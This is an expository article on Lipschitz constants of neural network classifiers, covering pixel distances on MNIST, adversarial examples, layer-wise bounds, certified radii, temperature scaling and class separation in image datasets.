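# Lipschitz constraints on neural networks and the meaning of distance between images

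## What the Lipschitz constant of a network measures

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can stretch the distance between two inputs. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Rudolf Lipschitz, a mathematician at Bonn, who wrote down a condition of this kind in 1864 while studying Fourier series and later used it to settle when a differential equation has exactly one solution. In machine learning the function is a neural network, and its Lipschitz constant limits how far the output can move when the input changes a little.

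A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The formula is computed in layers, where each layer's output is the next layer's input, and training adjusts the weights until the formula fits a set of examples. An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns a score for each class. The class with the largest score is the network's answer.

To speak of stretching, one needs a distance on each side. A distance, or metric, gives every pair of objects a number. The number is zero only when the two objects are identical, it is the same in both directions, and going from A to C by way of B is never shorter than going straight. With one distance for inputs and one for outputs, the Lipschitz condition on a function f reads

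d(f(x), f(x')) ≤ L · d(x, x') for all inputs x and x'.

The Lipschitz constant of a network f is the smallest number L for which D(f(x), f(x')) ≤ L · d(x, x') for all inputs x and x', where d measures distance between inputs and D measures distance between outputs. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, define it relative to a given pair of metrics, which is an important qualification. Dividing both sides by d(x, x') gives a more useful reading, in which L is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of distinct inputs. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, describe it loosely as a bound on the slope.

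The linear map diag(3, 0.5) sends a pair of numbers (a, b) to (3a, 0.5b). If we measure straight-line distance on both sides, moving the input by (1, 0) moves the output by (3, 0), a ratio of 3, while moving it by (0, 1) moves the output by (0, 0.5), a ratio of 0.5. A diagonal step of (1, 1) has length 1.41 and becomes (3, 0.5), with length 3.04, so the ratio is about 2.15. No direction gives a ratio above 3, because 9a² + 0.25b² can never exceed 9(a² + b²). The Lipschitz constant L is therefore 3, the same as for a map that triples every input, even though this map reaches that ratio along only one axis.

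For a network, the ratio depends on both the starting point and the direction, and L is its largest value over the entire input space, including images that look like television static. The condition applies to the scores, not the label. A label jumps from one class to another at a boundary, so, as Brau and colleagues point out, no classifier that ever changes its answer could satisfy the condition if it were applied to labels.

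### MNIST and the pixel distances

Much of the work on this subject uses MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits that Burges, Cortes and LeCun built from US National Institute of Standards and Technology data. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) describes the usual encoding, in which a pixel ranges from 0 for black to 255 for white. An MNIST classifier is therefore a function from 784 grey values to ten scores.

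According to the MNIST website, as quoted in *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018), the dataset's makers scaled each black-and-white digit to fit a 20 × 20 box, which produced the grey levels at the edges, and then shifted it so that its centre of mass sat in the middle of the frame. Without the centring, two copies of the same 7 in different corners would be far apart. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that people recognise essentially all the digits and that researchers widely consider the dataset too easy for current work. This easiness is an advantage when studying distance, because there is little dispute about what any image shows.

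A pixel distance compares two images position by position. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives the standard definitions of the three most common versions. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences, the ℓ∞ distance is the largest single pixel difference, and the ℓ0 distance is the number of pixels that differ. Of the 32 papers surveyed in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), 27 used distances from this family to measure the size of an attack.

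The three can disagree badly. Suppose pixels run from 0 to 1 and the image is a single white vertical stroke on black, one pixel wide and twenty tall. Arithmetic gives these distances from the original:

| Change to the image | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel changes by 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 784 |
| One background pixel turns white | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The stroke moves one pixel sideways | 6.3 | 1 | 40 |
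| The stroke moves ten pixels sideways | 6.3 | 1 | 40 |
| The stroke disappears | 4.5 | 1 | 20 |

The uniform change is the smallest of the five in ℓ∞ and by far the largest in ℓ0. L therefore also depends on the distance used for the input. A function that adds up all 784 pixels has L = 28 under ℓ2, 784 under ℓ∞, and 1 under ℓ0.

L also has units, so its value depends on how pixels are encoded. Suppose a network takes pixels between 0 and 1 and has L = 10 in ℓ2. If we add a first step that divides each pixel by 255, the network accepts images in the 0-to-255 encoding and gives every image the same scores as before. But any two images are now 255 times further apart, so L drops to 10/255, about 0.04. The same happens in ℓ∞, but in ℓ0 L does not change, because the number of changed pixels does not depend on the encoding. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal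 Encoders* (2021) uses the equivalence in the other direction: a network with constant L is equivalent to a network with constant 1 that receives its inputs multiplied by L, and the larger constant does not improve provable stability.

L also depends on the scale of the outputs and on how the distance between them is measured. Dividing all the scores by a positive number T divides L by T and leaves the largest score the largest, as *LiST* (2026) sets out. For a linear classifier whose scores pass through softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) gives L = D/(2√2) when the input and output distances are both ℓ2, where D is the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes. It treats the ℓ1 output distance, the sum of absolute differences, in a separate proposition. The two output distances differ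 even with two classes, where a rise of δ in one probability is a fall of δ in the other, which comes to √2·δ in ℓ2 and 2δ in ℓ1. A value such as L = 1 therefore means little without the scales and distances used for the inputs and outputs.

### Adversarial examples

People began to want a small L because image classifiers fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly so that the model's answer changes although the right answer does not. Brau and colleagues credit the systematic study of these failures to Biggio and colleagues, who came to it from computer security, and independently to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, who named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013).

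Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest ℓ2 change that would make a network give a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel in the permitted range. The exact problem is hard, so they approximated it with a numerical optimiser, which succeeded for every network and image they tried. One of their MNIST networks, with two hidden layers of 100 units, made errors on 1.64% of the test images. An average change of 0.058 per pixel on the 0-to-1 scale (a root mean square, equal to an ℓ2 distance of about 1.6) reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors in the same network, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of images. So the network was quite stable in most directions and very unstable in a few, like diag(3, 0.5) but in 784 dimensions and with a much larger ratio between the axes.

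A bound on L addresses this directly, because it covers all directions at once, including the ones that random noise almost never hits. It also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. That was a large part of the appeal: Brau and colleagues describe a long run of defences that worked against the attacks of their day and then gave way to stronger or merely better-tuned ones. Szegedy and colleagues already saw the logic and its limit. Large bounds, they wrote, do not imply that adversarial examples exist, whereas small ones rule them out, and they suggested penalising the bounds during training. (How small is small enough depends on how far the winning score leads the others.)

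### Bounding L through the layers

Nobody can test every pair of images, so the Lipschitz constant is usually bounded layer by layer. If the first layer stretches distances by at most L₁ and the second by at most L₂, the two together stretch them by at most L₁·L₂, and the same rule extends to the whole network. The factors are often easy to compute. For a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a constant, the factor in ℓ2 is the largest singular value of W, which is the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. In ℓ∞ it is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, has a factor of 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves the product rule for general ℓp distances. It also corrects some constants used in earlier papers, from 1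 to 1/2 for softmax and from 1 to 1/4 for the sigmoid function. The larger constants still give valid bounds, but looser ones.

The main problem with multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants is that the resulting bound can be loose. The linear maps diag(3, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 3) each have constant 3, so the product is 9, but applying one after the other multiplies both coordinates by only 1.5, because each map shrinks the direction that the other stretches. Activation functions can loosen the bound further, as Huster and colleagues show with the absolute value |x|, which has constant 1. A network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). In ℓ∞, the layer that produces the pair (x, −x) has constant 1 and the layer that adds the two results has constant 2, so the product is 2, even though at most one ReLU is active for any input. They proved that no other arrangement of linear layers and ReLUs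 gets the product for this function below 2.

In real networks, the slack multiplies across layers. For the eight weight layers of AlexNet, an early and influential image classifier, Szegedy and colleagues computed factors between 2.75 and 11, whose product is roughly 790,000. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) trained MNIST networks of increasing depth and compared the product with a refined bound that accounts for misalignment between neighbouring layers, and with the steepest slope found by numerical search, which is a lower bound on L.

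| Layers | Product of layer constants | Refined bound | Steepest slope found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 174 | 86 | 25.5 |
| 5 | 790 | 335 | 22.2 |
| 7 | 12,141 | 3,629 | 43.6 |
| 10 | 4.5 million | 820,000 | 107.8 |

The true L lies between the last two columns. Scaman and Virmaux think the search figures are probably too low, and they checked this on small networks with two inputs, where a fine grid comes close to the true value. For ten layers, the grid gave 17.1, the search 5.8 and the product 19,248. The search was therefore too low by a factor of about three, and the product too high by a factor of over a thousand. These factors may not hold exactly in 784 dimensions, but they suggest that most of the gap in the table comes from the product being too high.

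Computing L exactly would remove the slack, but the problem is intractable in general. Scaman and Virmaux proved that it is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks in ℓ2, so there is probably no method whose running time stays manageable as networks grow. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extends the result to every ℓp distance and shows that for three layers even approximating L within any fixed factor is NP-hard. This is because one can attach a single extra ReLU to a network so that the new network has L above zero exactly when the old one has a positive output somewhere. Any such approximation must distinguish zero from non-zero, so it would also determine whether the old network has a positive output, which is already known to be hard. Exact computation remains possible on a smaller scale. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant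 of ReLU Networks* (2020) gives a method for a single output over a limited region of inputs.

The product rule gives no useful bound when a layer's own Lipschitz constant is very large or infinite. Batch normalisation, a common aid to training, rescales each feature to a standard size across a group of inputs, which stretches distances when it divides by a small number. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, proved that L can then grow exponentially with depth even when every weight matrix has norm 1. In their example, barely visible pixel noise makes the network misclassify an MNIST image of a 5, but the network still answers 5 after much stronger noise that follows the image's structure and makes it look more like an 8. Attention layers, the core of today's language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant over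 unrestricted inputs, because they multiply the input by quantities that depend on the input.

### Building networks with a known bound

Ordinary training does not produce a small bound, so researchers impose one. Most aim for a 1-Lipschitz network, whose output never changes by more than its input does, measured in the chosen distances. Anil and colleagues note that multiplying the output by K gives a bound of K, so the same approach works for other bounds.

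The lightest method adds a penalty to the loss that training minimises. Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, penalise each weight matrix W by the size of WᵀW − I, where I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero exactly when W is orthogonal, which for a square matrix means that it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their ℓ2 length. Because training must also fit the data, W ends up close to orthogonal but not exactly so. Multiplying the layer constants after training still gives a valid bound, but not the intended one.

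Constraining the weights by construction avoids the compromise. Training adjusts a free matrix θ, and a fixed formula converts θ into a W that stretches no vector by more than a factor of 1. The simplest formula divides θ by its largest singular value. Brau and colleagues warn that the standard iterative estimate of that value approaches it from below, so stopping early leaves W slightly too large. Another formula takes the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, which is orthogonal for any θ. In two dimensions it is a rotation. The formula has to run for every layer throughout training, which adds computation.

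*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) drops the conversion and changes the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. An ordinary update subtracts a small matrix from W, and the result is generally no longer orthogonal. The LipNeXt optimiser removes the part of the update that points away from the orthogonal matrices, then multiplies W by a small rotation, which keeps it orthogonal. Because the steps are small, a few terms of a series approximate each rotation well enough. Once per pass through the training data, the optimiser resets W to the nearest orthogonal matrix to clear the accumulated error.

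Orthogonal matrices stretch every direction equally, so they have no steepest direction to misalign with the next layer's. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the linear layers therefore gives the exact constant of their composition. ReLU can still reduce the slope. Anil and colleagues proved that a network with weights under this kind of constraint and activations like ReLU can have slope 1 almost everywhere only if it is linear, so it cannot represent even |x|. They replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts the numbers within small groups and so preserves the length of every vector.

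### What the ratio requires of the two distances

Methods that constrain a network's Lipschitz constant L limit the ratio of the distance between outputs to the distance between inputs, whether or not those distances are meaningful. The ratio is informative about images only if closer images are more alike. A given distance must also represent the same amount of change throughout the input space, or a single L cannot describe the whole space.

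The stroke in the table fails the first test because erasing it gives a smaller ℓ2 distance than moving it by one pixel, though most people would call the moved stroke the same picture. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) argues more generally that a slight shift or rotation can be hardly noticeable yet produce a large pixel distance, while a change with a small pixel distance can remove an edge that people rely on. The second test is no easier to pass. Changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an ℓ2 distance of 2.8 and only tints the image a faint grey. Turning eight black pixels white gives the same distance, and might be enough to close the top of a 4 and make it a 9.

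Distance between scores can also fail to reflect changes in the network's prediction. If all ten scores rise by 1, the output moves by √10, about 3.2, but the label and the softmax probabilities stay the same. Near a tie, a movement of 0.1 can change the label. These constructed cases prove only that failure is possible. Whether a small L is worth having depends on how well pixel distance and score distance pass the two tests on real digits and trained networks, at the sizes of change that matter.

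## What the theorems guarantee, and how the output scale enters

A bound on L limits how fast the scores can change. To know when the answer can change, one also needs the margin, which is the gap between the largest score and the second largest. If the margin is large and the scores change slowly, the image must move some distance before another class can have the largest score, and a short theorem gives that distance.

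### The certified radius

Suppose a network has Lipschitz constant L with ℓ2 distance on both sides, and class y wins at image x. Pick any rival class j. Moving the image by a distance r changes the score of y by some amount a and the score of j by some amount b, so the lead changes by a − b. The two changes are part of the movement of the whole score vector, so √(a² + b²) is at most L·r. For a fixed value of √(a² + b²), the lead changes most when the two scores move by equal amounts in opposite directions, and then it changes by √2 times that value. The difference between two scores therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2·L, and j cannot overtake y while √2·L·r is smaller than the lead. The runner-up has the smallest lead to make up, which gives

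certified radius = margin / (√2·L).

With scores of 4.0 and 1.5 and L = 1, the radius is 2.5/√2 ≈ 1.77. No image within that ℓ2 distance of x can receive a different label. The calculation uses only the scores, so it requires one run of the network.

The √2 comes from how we measure distance between outputs. Brau and colleagues state the theorem for every ℓp distance, and *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives the same constants in another form. If we use ℓ∞ for both inputs and outputs, each of the two scores can change by the full L·r, so the radius is margin/(2L). If we use ℓ1 for both, the changes in the two scores can add up to at most L·r, so the radius is margin/L. If we know only that each score taken separately is 1-Lipschitz, the factor is 2 even for ℓ2 inputs, and the radius in the example falls to 1.25. A two-class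 network can also output a single score f(x) whose sign determines the class, and the radius is then |f(x)|/L.

The theorem guarantees that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. As Brau and colleagues point out, a network that is confidently wrong about an image stays confidently wrong throughout the certified radius. Certified robust accuracy does not count such images as correct, but it still relies on the assumption that the right answer is the same everywhere within the radius, and nothing in the derivation supports that assumption.

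The theorems also assume exact real numbers, while programs compute with rounded ones, so the guarantees may not hold for the code. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler, Syeda and Murray, who found exploitable flaws in the reference code of a well-known certification method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but more images had adversarial examples within that distance than were left uncertified, so some of the certificates were false.

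### Rescaling the scores

Multiplying every score in the example by 10 changes the scores to 40 and 15, the margin from 2.5 to 25, and L from 1 to 10. The radius is 25/14.1, which is still 1.77. Every image keeps its label and its certified radius. A classifier's robustness therefore has to be judged by the ratio of margin to L, not by L alone.

In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) use this to argue about what 1-Lipschitz networks can do. Any network g built from standard layers has a finite Lipschitz constant L, even if nobody knows its value. The network g/L is 1-Lipschitz and has the same decision boundary, accuracy and vulnerability to attack as g. Even a very fragile network can therefore be made 1-Lipschitz, though its margins become tiny.

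Brau and colleagues illustrate such a case with an image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They followed the margin of an ordinary network (a ResNet-56) from the image towards the decision boundary, and it fell from 10.2 to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. By the theorem, L must be at least about 100 for the margin to fall that steeply. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34. Its answer was stable over more than three times the distance, even though its margin was thirty times smaller.

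### Temperature does the work of L in training

If dividing by L changes nothing, one may wonder why anybody constrains L during training. The reason is that the training loss has a scale of its own. Most classifiers train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right class. In the two-class case that probability is 1/(1 + exp(−τ·f(x))) when the right answer is the positive class. Here τ is a setting called the temperature, which most software silently leaves at 1. Since τ multiplies f, training a 1-Lipschitz network at τ = 10 is the same as training a 10-Lipschitz network at τ = 1. (Many papers divide by the temperature instead, which swaps the meaning of high and low.)

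For an image at distance 1 from the boundary, a 1-Lipschitz score can be at most 1. At τ = 1, the probability of the right class is therefore at most 0.73 and the loss is at least 0.31, even when the answer is correct. At τ = 10, the probability can reach 0.99995, which brings the loss close to zero. With a low temperature, then, training continues to widen the margins on images that the network already gets right, at the expense of getting some difficult images wrong. With a high temperature, only images near the boundary or on the wrong side of it contribute much to the loss. Béthune and colleagues found this trade-off in their CIFAR-10 experiments. At τ = 0.25, a 1-Lipschitz network had 40.6% accuracy, with 29.7% of the test images correct and certified to an ℓ2 radius of 0.42. At τ = 8, accuracy rose to 62.8%, but the certified share fell to 2.0%. They attribute part of these networks'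 poor reputation to the default τ = 1, and reached 88.2% accuracy with a small one after tuning the loss.

Without a constraint, the network can always lower its cross-entropy by scaling up its scores. Béthune and colleagues proved that L must grow without limit as the training loss approaches zero. The proof needs only two training images with different labels. Their scores must go to plus and minus infinity while the distance between the images stays fixed, so the distance between the scores divided by the distance between the images grows without limit. On MNIST, they found that the largest layer constant of an ordinary network grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while accuracy on held-out images stayed at around 99%. The measured L of an unconstrained network therefore depends partly on when training stopped.

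*LiST*, from July 2026, builds on this exchange between temperature and L. Its baselines keep the loss fixed and train CIFAR-10 networks with different values of L:

| L in training | Accuracy | Correct and certified to ℓ2 0.14 | Correct under attack at ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
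| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% |

So L does matter during training, because it determines what the network can gain under a given loss. L = 4 gives better results than L = 1 in every column, so the smallest value is not the best. The last row also shows that a certified radius can be much smaller than the actual distance to the boundary. At L = 128, almost no image has a certified radius of 0.14, yet a strong set of attacks allowed more than three times that distance failed on about a third of the test images. The certificate uses the steepest slope the network could have anywhere, but the slope between a particular image and the boundary may be much gentler.

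Rescaling after training cannot reproduce these differences. *LiST* tests calibration, where a network is calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at other confidence levels. A trained 1-Lipschitz network was best calibrated when its scores were multiplied by about 1.85, whereas among networks trained with different constants, the best calibrated had L of about 32. *LiST* attributes most of the gap between 1.85 and 32 to the much lower accuracy of the 1-Lipschitz network. Its method adjusts L after every pass through the data until the scores need no rescaling. On CIFAR-10 this settled at L ≈ 34.7 with the full 50,000 training images and at 5.2 with 1,000. This is a sensible way to choose L for calibrated probabilities, but it does not maximise the guarantee. The calibrated networks had a certified robust accuracy of 34.5% at radius 0.14,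 against 62.1% for L = 4.

### Do constrained networks lose expressive power?

Huster and colleagues argued in 2018 that a Lipschitz constraint limits what a classifier can represent, although the rescaling argument seems to show that it does not. Their example was |x|, which has a true Lipschitz constant of 1, while any ReLU network that computes it has a layer-by-layer bound (the product of the layers' constants) of at least 2 in ℓ∞. Their theorem covers ReLU networks in general. Along any straight line through the input space, the absolute changes in the output's slope, plus the absolute slopes at the two far ends, add up to at most twice the product of the layer constants. For |x| the slope changes by 2 and the ends contribute 1 each, so the product is at least 2. A zigzag with slopes of ±1 and n corners needs a product of at least n + 1, though its true constant is still 1.

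Both arguments are right, because they concern different things. Consider a classifier with the single score |x| − 1, whose decision boundary is at −1 and 1. The point x = 3 has a score of 2 and lies at distance 2 from the boundary, but the Lipschitz bound of 2 alone certifies a radius of only 2/2 = 1. Dividing the score by 2 lowers the bound to 1 without moving the boundary, but it also lowers the score at x = 3 to 1, so the certified radius is still 1. The rescaled network classifies every point as before, but the radius it certifies at x = 3 is half the true distance to the boundary. For the zigzag, the certified share of the distance shrinks with every corner.

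Huster and colleagues saw signs of this on MNIST. They trained a network with 500 hidden units and a penalty on the product of its layer constants. Strengthening the penalty enlarged the certified radii up to a point, beyond which it lowered accuracy on unchanged images and no longer improved the radii. Certificates were similar on training and test images, which suggested to them that the networks were too weak to fit the data with large margins, not that they were overfitting.

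One reply is to replace ReLU with GroupSort, which can represent |x| exactly. The first layer produces the pair (x, −x), sorting puts the larger value, |x|, in a known position, and the last layer selects it. Each step has Lipschitz constant 1 in ℓ∞. Anil and colleagues proved that networks of this kind can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output arbitrarily closely on a closed and bounded region. Their proof constrains the absolute values of the weights in each row after the first layer. They left open whether the result also holds when the constraint is on the largest singular value, the usual choice for ℓ2 certificates, although they found no function that such networks failed to approximate in practice. Brau and colleagues still describe the case of several outputs as unknown. They also report a 2025 proof by Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb that ReLU is sufficient if the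 layers are residual, meaning that each adds its input to its output. The limit that Huster and colleagues found is therefore due to using plain stacks of ReLU layers and to how they are bounded.

In ℓ∞ the limit can be far more severe than a factor of 2. Zhang and colleagues studied data in which each of d inputs is either 0 or 1, so different examples are at ℓ∞ distance 1 and a radius of 1/2 is possible in principle. Suppose the label is "at least one input is 1". In a linear score with constant 1, the absolute weights sum to at most 1, so some input has a weight of at most 1/d. Turning on only that input changes the label but moves the score by at most 1/d, so the certified radius is at most 1/(2d). They proved that extra layers do not help as long as each activation acts on one number at a time. For an input the size of an MNIST image, the limit is about 0.0006 instead of 0.5. MNIST pixels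 are mostly close to black or white, and they think this helps explain why such networks did badly on MNIST in ℓ∞.

Sorting avoids this limit too, because the largest of d numbers is a 1-Lipschitz function in ℓ∞ and computes exactly the label in question. But sorting in pairs, which takes less computation and is what people use in practice, can need a depth proportional to d. Zhang and colleagues also analysed networks whose units compute ℓ∞ distances, and found that two layers are enough for these.

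In an experiment, Béthune and colleagues assigned a random label to every training image in CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and trained a three-layer 1-Lipschitz network with sorting activations on them. The network fitted 99.96% of the labels. When trained with a loss designed for large margins, it fitted 99.8% and had a robust accuracy of 91% on the training images at a radius of 0.14. Its accuracy on new images was 1%, which is chance.

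This result shows that a 1-Lipschitz network can draw complex boundaries. It also shows that a network can earn certificates without learning anything about the pictures, since this one was provably stable around most of the images it had memorised. That stability required only some pixel distance between images with different labels.

In practice, Lipschitz networks are still less accurate than ordinary ones. In *LiST*, an ordinary ResNet-18 reached 93.0% on CIFAR-10, more than four points above the Lipschitz network with L = 128. A 1-Lipschitz function can have any decision boundary that an ordinary network can, so in principle the value of L cannot be the cause of this gap. The architecture and the difficulty of training are more likely causes.

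### Scores, probabilities or labels

So far the output distance has been a distance between scores. L would be infinite on a continuous input space if we used the more natural distance between labels, 0 when they agree and 1 when they differ, because this distance jumps at the boundary. If two images at distance D have different labels, the image halfway between them differs in label from at least one of them, which gives a pair with different labels at distance D/2. After n halvings the input distance is D/2ⁿ and the label distance is still 1, so the ratio of output distance to input distance is 2ⁿ/D, which has no upper limit.

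Pixel values in real image files are discrete, usually with only 256 levels. On the 0-to-1 scale, two different images are therefore at least 1/255 apart in ℓ2, so L for labels is at most 255. But changing one pixel by one level at a time can turn any image into any other, and if the two images have different labels, the label must change at some step. So every classifier that assigns more than one label has L = 255 exactly, and L can't distinguish between these classifiers.

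Probabilities are a more serious candidate, because people usually read them off a classifier. Softmax has a constant of 1/2 in ℓ2, so a network whose scores have constant L has probabilities with constant at most L/2. In the earlier example, assuming only two classes, scores of 4.0 and 1.5 give probabilities of 0.92 and 0.08, a gap of 0.85, and a certified radius of 0.85/(√2·0.5) = 1.20. This radius is valid, though smaller than the 1.77 obtained from the scores. Multiplying the scores by 10 leaves every predicted class unchanged but reduces the radius from probabilities to 0.14. The bound on the constant grows tenfold to 5, but the gap can grow only to 1 because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1. The radius from scores is the same at every scale because the margin and L grow together.

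Stretching the probability scale near 0 and 1 can repair this. Randomized smoothing, another certification method, does so in effect. It adds Gaussian noise to an image many times, runs any classifier on each noisy copy and takes a vote. Brau and colleagues explain that applying the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function to a class's share of the votes gives a function with Lipschitz constant 1/s in ℓ2, where s is the standard deviation of the noise. The constant depends only on the noise. With s = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10% for the top two classes, the certified radius is 0.64. The true shares must be estimated from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability, and each image takes many runs of the classifier.

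### Scores that measure distance

Using the signed distance function of a two-class classifier as the score removes the freedom of scale. This function gives each image its distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, and it is automatically 1-Lipschitz. If x and x' are on the same side, one can reach the boundary from either image by going to the other and then taking the shortest route, so their distances to the boundary differ by at most d(x, x'). If they are on opposite sides, the straight line between them crosses the boundary, so the two distances add up to at most d(x, x').

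For any 1-Lipschitz score, |f(x)| is a lower bound on the distance from x to the boundary, and for a signed distance function it equals that distance. A signed distance function's certificates therefore cannot be improved without moving the boundary, and a single step of length |f(x)| in the direction that reduces |f| fastest leads to the nearest boundary point. Béthune and colleagues proved that, among the 1-Lipschitz classifiers with the fewest possible errors, the signed distance function of the best classifier gives the largest certificates. Accepting more errors allows a larger average certificate, and the extreme case is connected to the Wasserstein-1 distance. Nobody can write down the best classifier's signed distance function for digits, because its boundary is unknown.

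The output of a signed distance function can be interpreted on its own, because a value of 2 means that the boundary is 2 units away. But the units come from the input distance, so the score is only as meaningful as that distance. In the earlier example, erasing the white stroke, twenty pixels tall, changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of 4.5, while moving the stroke sideways by one pixel changes it by 6.3. If the function gives that image the value 5, it guarantees that the label stays the same when the stroke is erased, but not when it is moved by one pixel.

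*Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Béthune, Novello and colleagues, 2023) trains a network to learn a signed distance function from examples of a single class, such as one MNIST digit. The network learns to separate these examples from artificial images that start as random noise and move step by step towards the current boundary. In theory, the best 1-Lipschitz function for the paper's loss is the signed distance to the class, up to a small offset. But the average slope on image data was hard to raise above 0.3, and a true signed distance function has slope 1, so the learned values are probably well short of the real distances.

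Béthune and colleagues describe a second limitation in the appendix to that paper. Their construction works for any norm in which the network is 1-Lipschitz, but they write that ℓ2 and ℓ∞ are often meaningful for tabular data and not for images, so guarantees about distance are "less useful in pixel space". In their view, the certificates still protect against attacks but otherwise have no semantic interpretation. They don't support this judgement with a measurement, but it carries some weight because they had just built a method on pixel distance.

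### Converting a radius from one norm to another

A certified radius also depends on which pixel distance it refers to, and converting it to another distance can make it much smaller. If all d pixels change by the same amount e, the ℓ∞ distance is e and the ℓ2 distance is √d·e, which is the largest ℓ2 distance possible for that ℓ∞ distance. An ℓ2 radius of r therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of r/√d, but no larger one unless we know more about the network.

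An MNIST image has 784 pixels and √784 = 28, so an ℓ2 radius of 1.58 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.056, or about 14 of the 255 steps between black and white. The same ℓ2 radius covers turning any two pixels from black to white (a distance of 1.41), but not three (1.73). Conversely, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 allows every pixel to change by 0.3, for an ℓ2 distance of up to 8.4, but it guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.3, because the whole ℓ2 change may fall on one pixel.

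Converting an ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius divides it by √d, where d is the number of values in the image, so the guarantee shrinks more for larger images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, counting three colours per pixel, and √3072 is about 55. The radius of 0.14 used in the *LiST* experiments therefore becomes 0.0025 in ℓ∞, which is less than one step on the 255-step scale. Randomized smoothing has a more fundamental limit. Zhang and colleagues cite several proofs that it cannot give useful ℓ∞ guarantees beyond a radius of order 1/√d.

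## How far apart MNIST digits are in pixel distance

The white stroke from the earlier examples is twenty pixels tall and one wide. Moving it sideways by one pixel changes the image by √40 ≈ 6.32 in ℓ2 distance, while erasing it changes the image by only √20 ≈ 4.47. In ℓ∞, both distances are 1, the maximum.

This oddity arises partly because the stroke is so thin. If the stroke is three pixels wide, shifting it by one pixel still changes only one column at each edge, so the ℓ2 distance is still 6.32, while erasing it changes sixty pixels and gives a distance of √60 ≈ 7.75. Erasing the stroke is now the larger change, as most people would judge it to be. A two-pixel shift reverses the order again, because it changes eighty pixels and gives a distance of 8.94. For shifts of three pixels or more, the distance stays at 10.95. The ℓ2 distance therefore grows with the shift only up to about the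 width of the stroke.

### Distances between the classes

Whether 6.32 is large depends on how far apart real digits are. Huster and colleagues measured the distance from each image to the nearest image of another class, and reported the value that 95% of images reach or exceed. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) looked for the smallest such distance in the whole dataset, using only the ℓ∞ distance. They call a dataset r-separated if images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, so balls of radius r around two such images do not overlap.

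| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of images are at least this far from another class, ℓ2 | 4.06 | 4.58 |
| The same in ℓ∞ | 0.980 | 0.392 |
| Smallest distance between training images of different classes, ℓ∞ | 0.737 | 0.212 |
| Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class, ℓ∞ | 0.812 | 0.220 |
| r, half the smallest training distance | 0.369 | 0.106 |
| Common test radius, ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 0.031 |

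*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) lists the common test radii. Yang and colleagues used a smaller radius of 0.1 for MNIST. In both cases r is larger than the test radius, though the margin on MNIST is small at 0.3.

In some other datasets, the result holds only after a few images are removed. SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, contains the same image twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5. This makes its separation zero, and no classifier can be right about both copies. Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 training images and measured a separation of 0.094. *OCCAM* (2024) reports the same pattern in Tiny ImageNet, where 4 of 40,000 images are duplicates with different labels.

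In ℓ2 distance, one MNIST image in twenty lies within 4.06 of an image of a different digit. This is less than the distance of 6.32 between the thin stroke and the same stroke shifted by one pixel.

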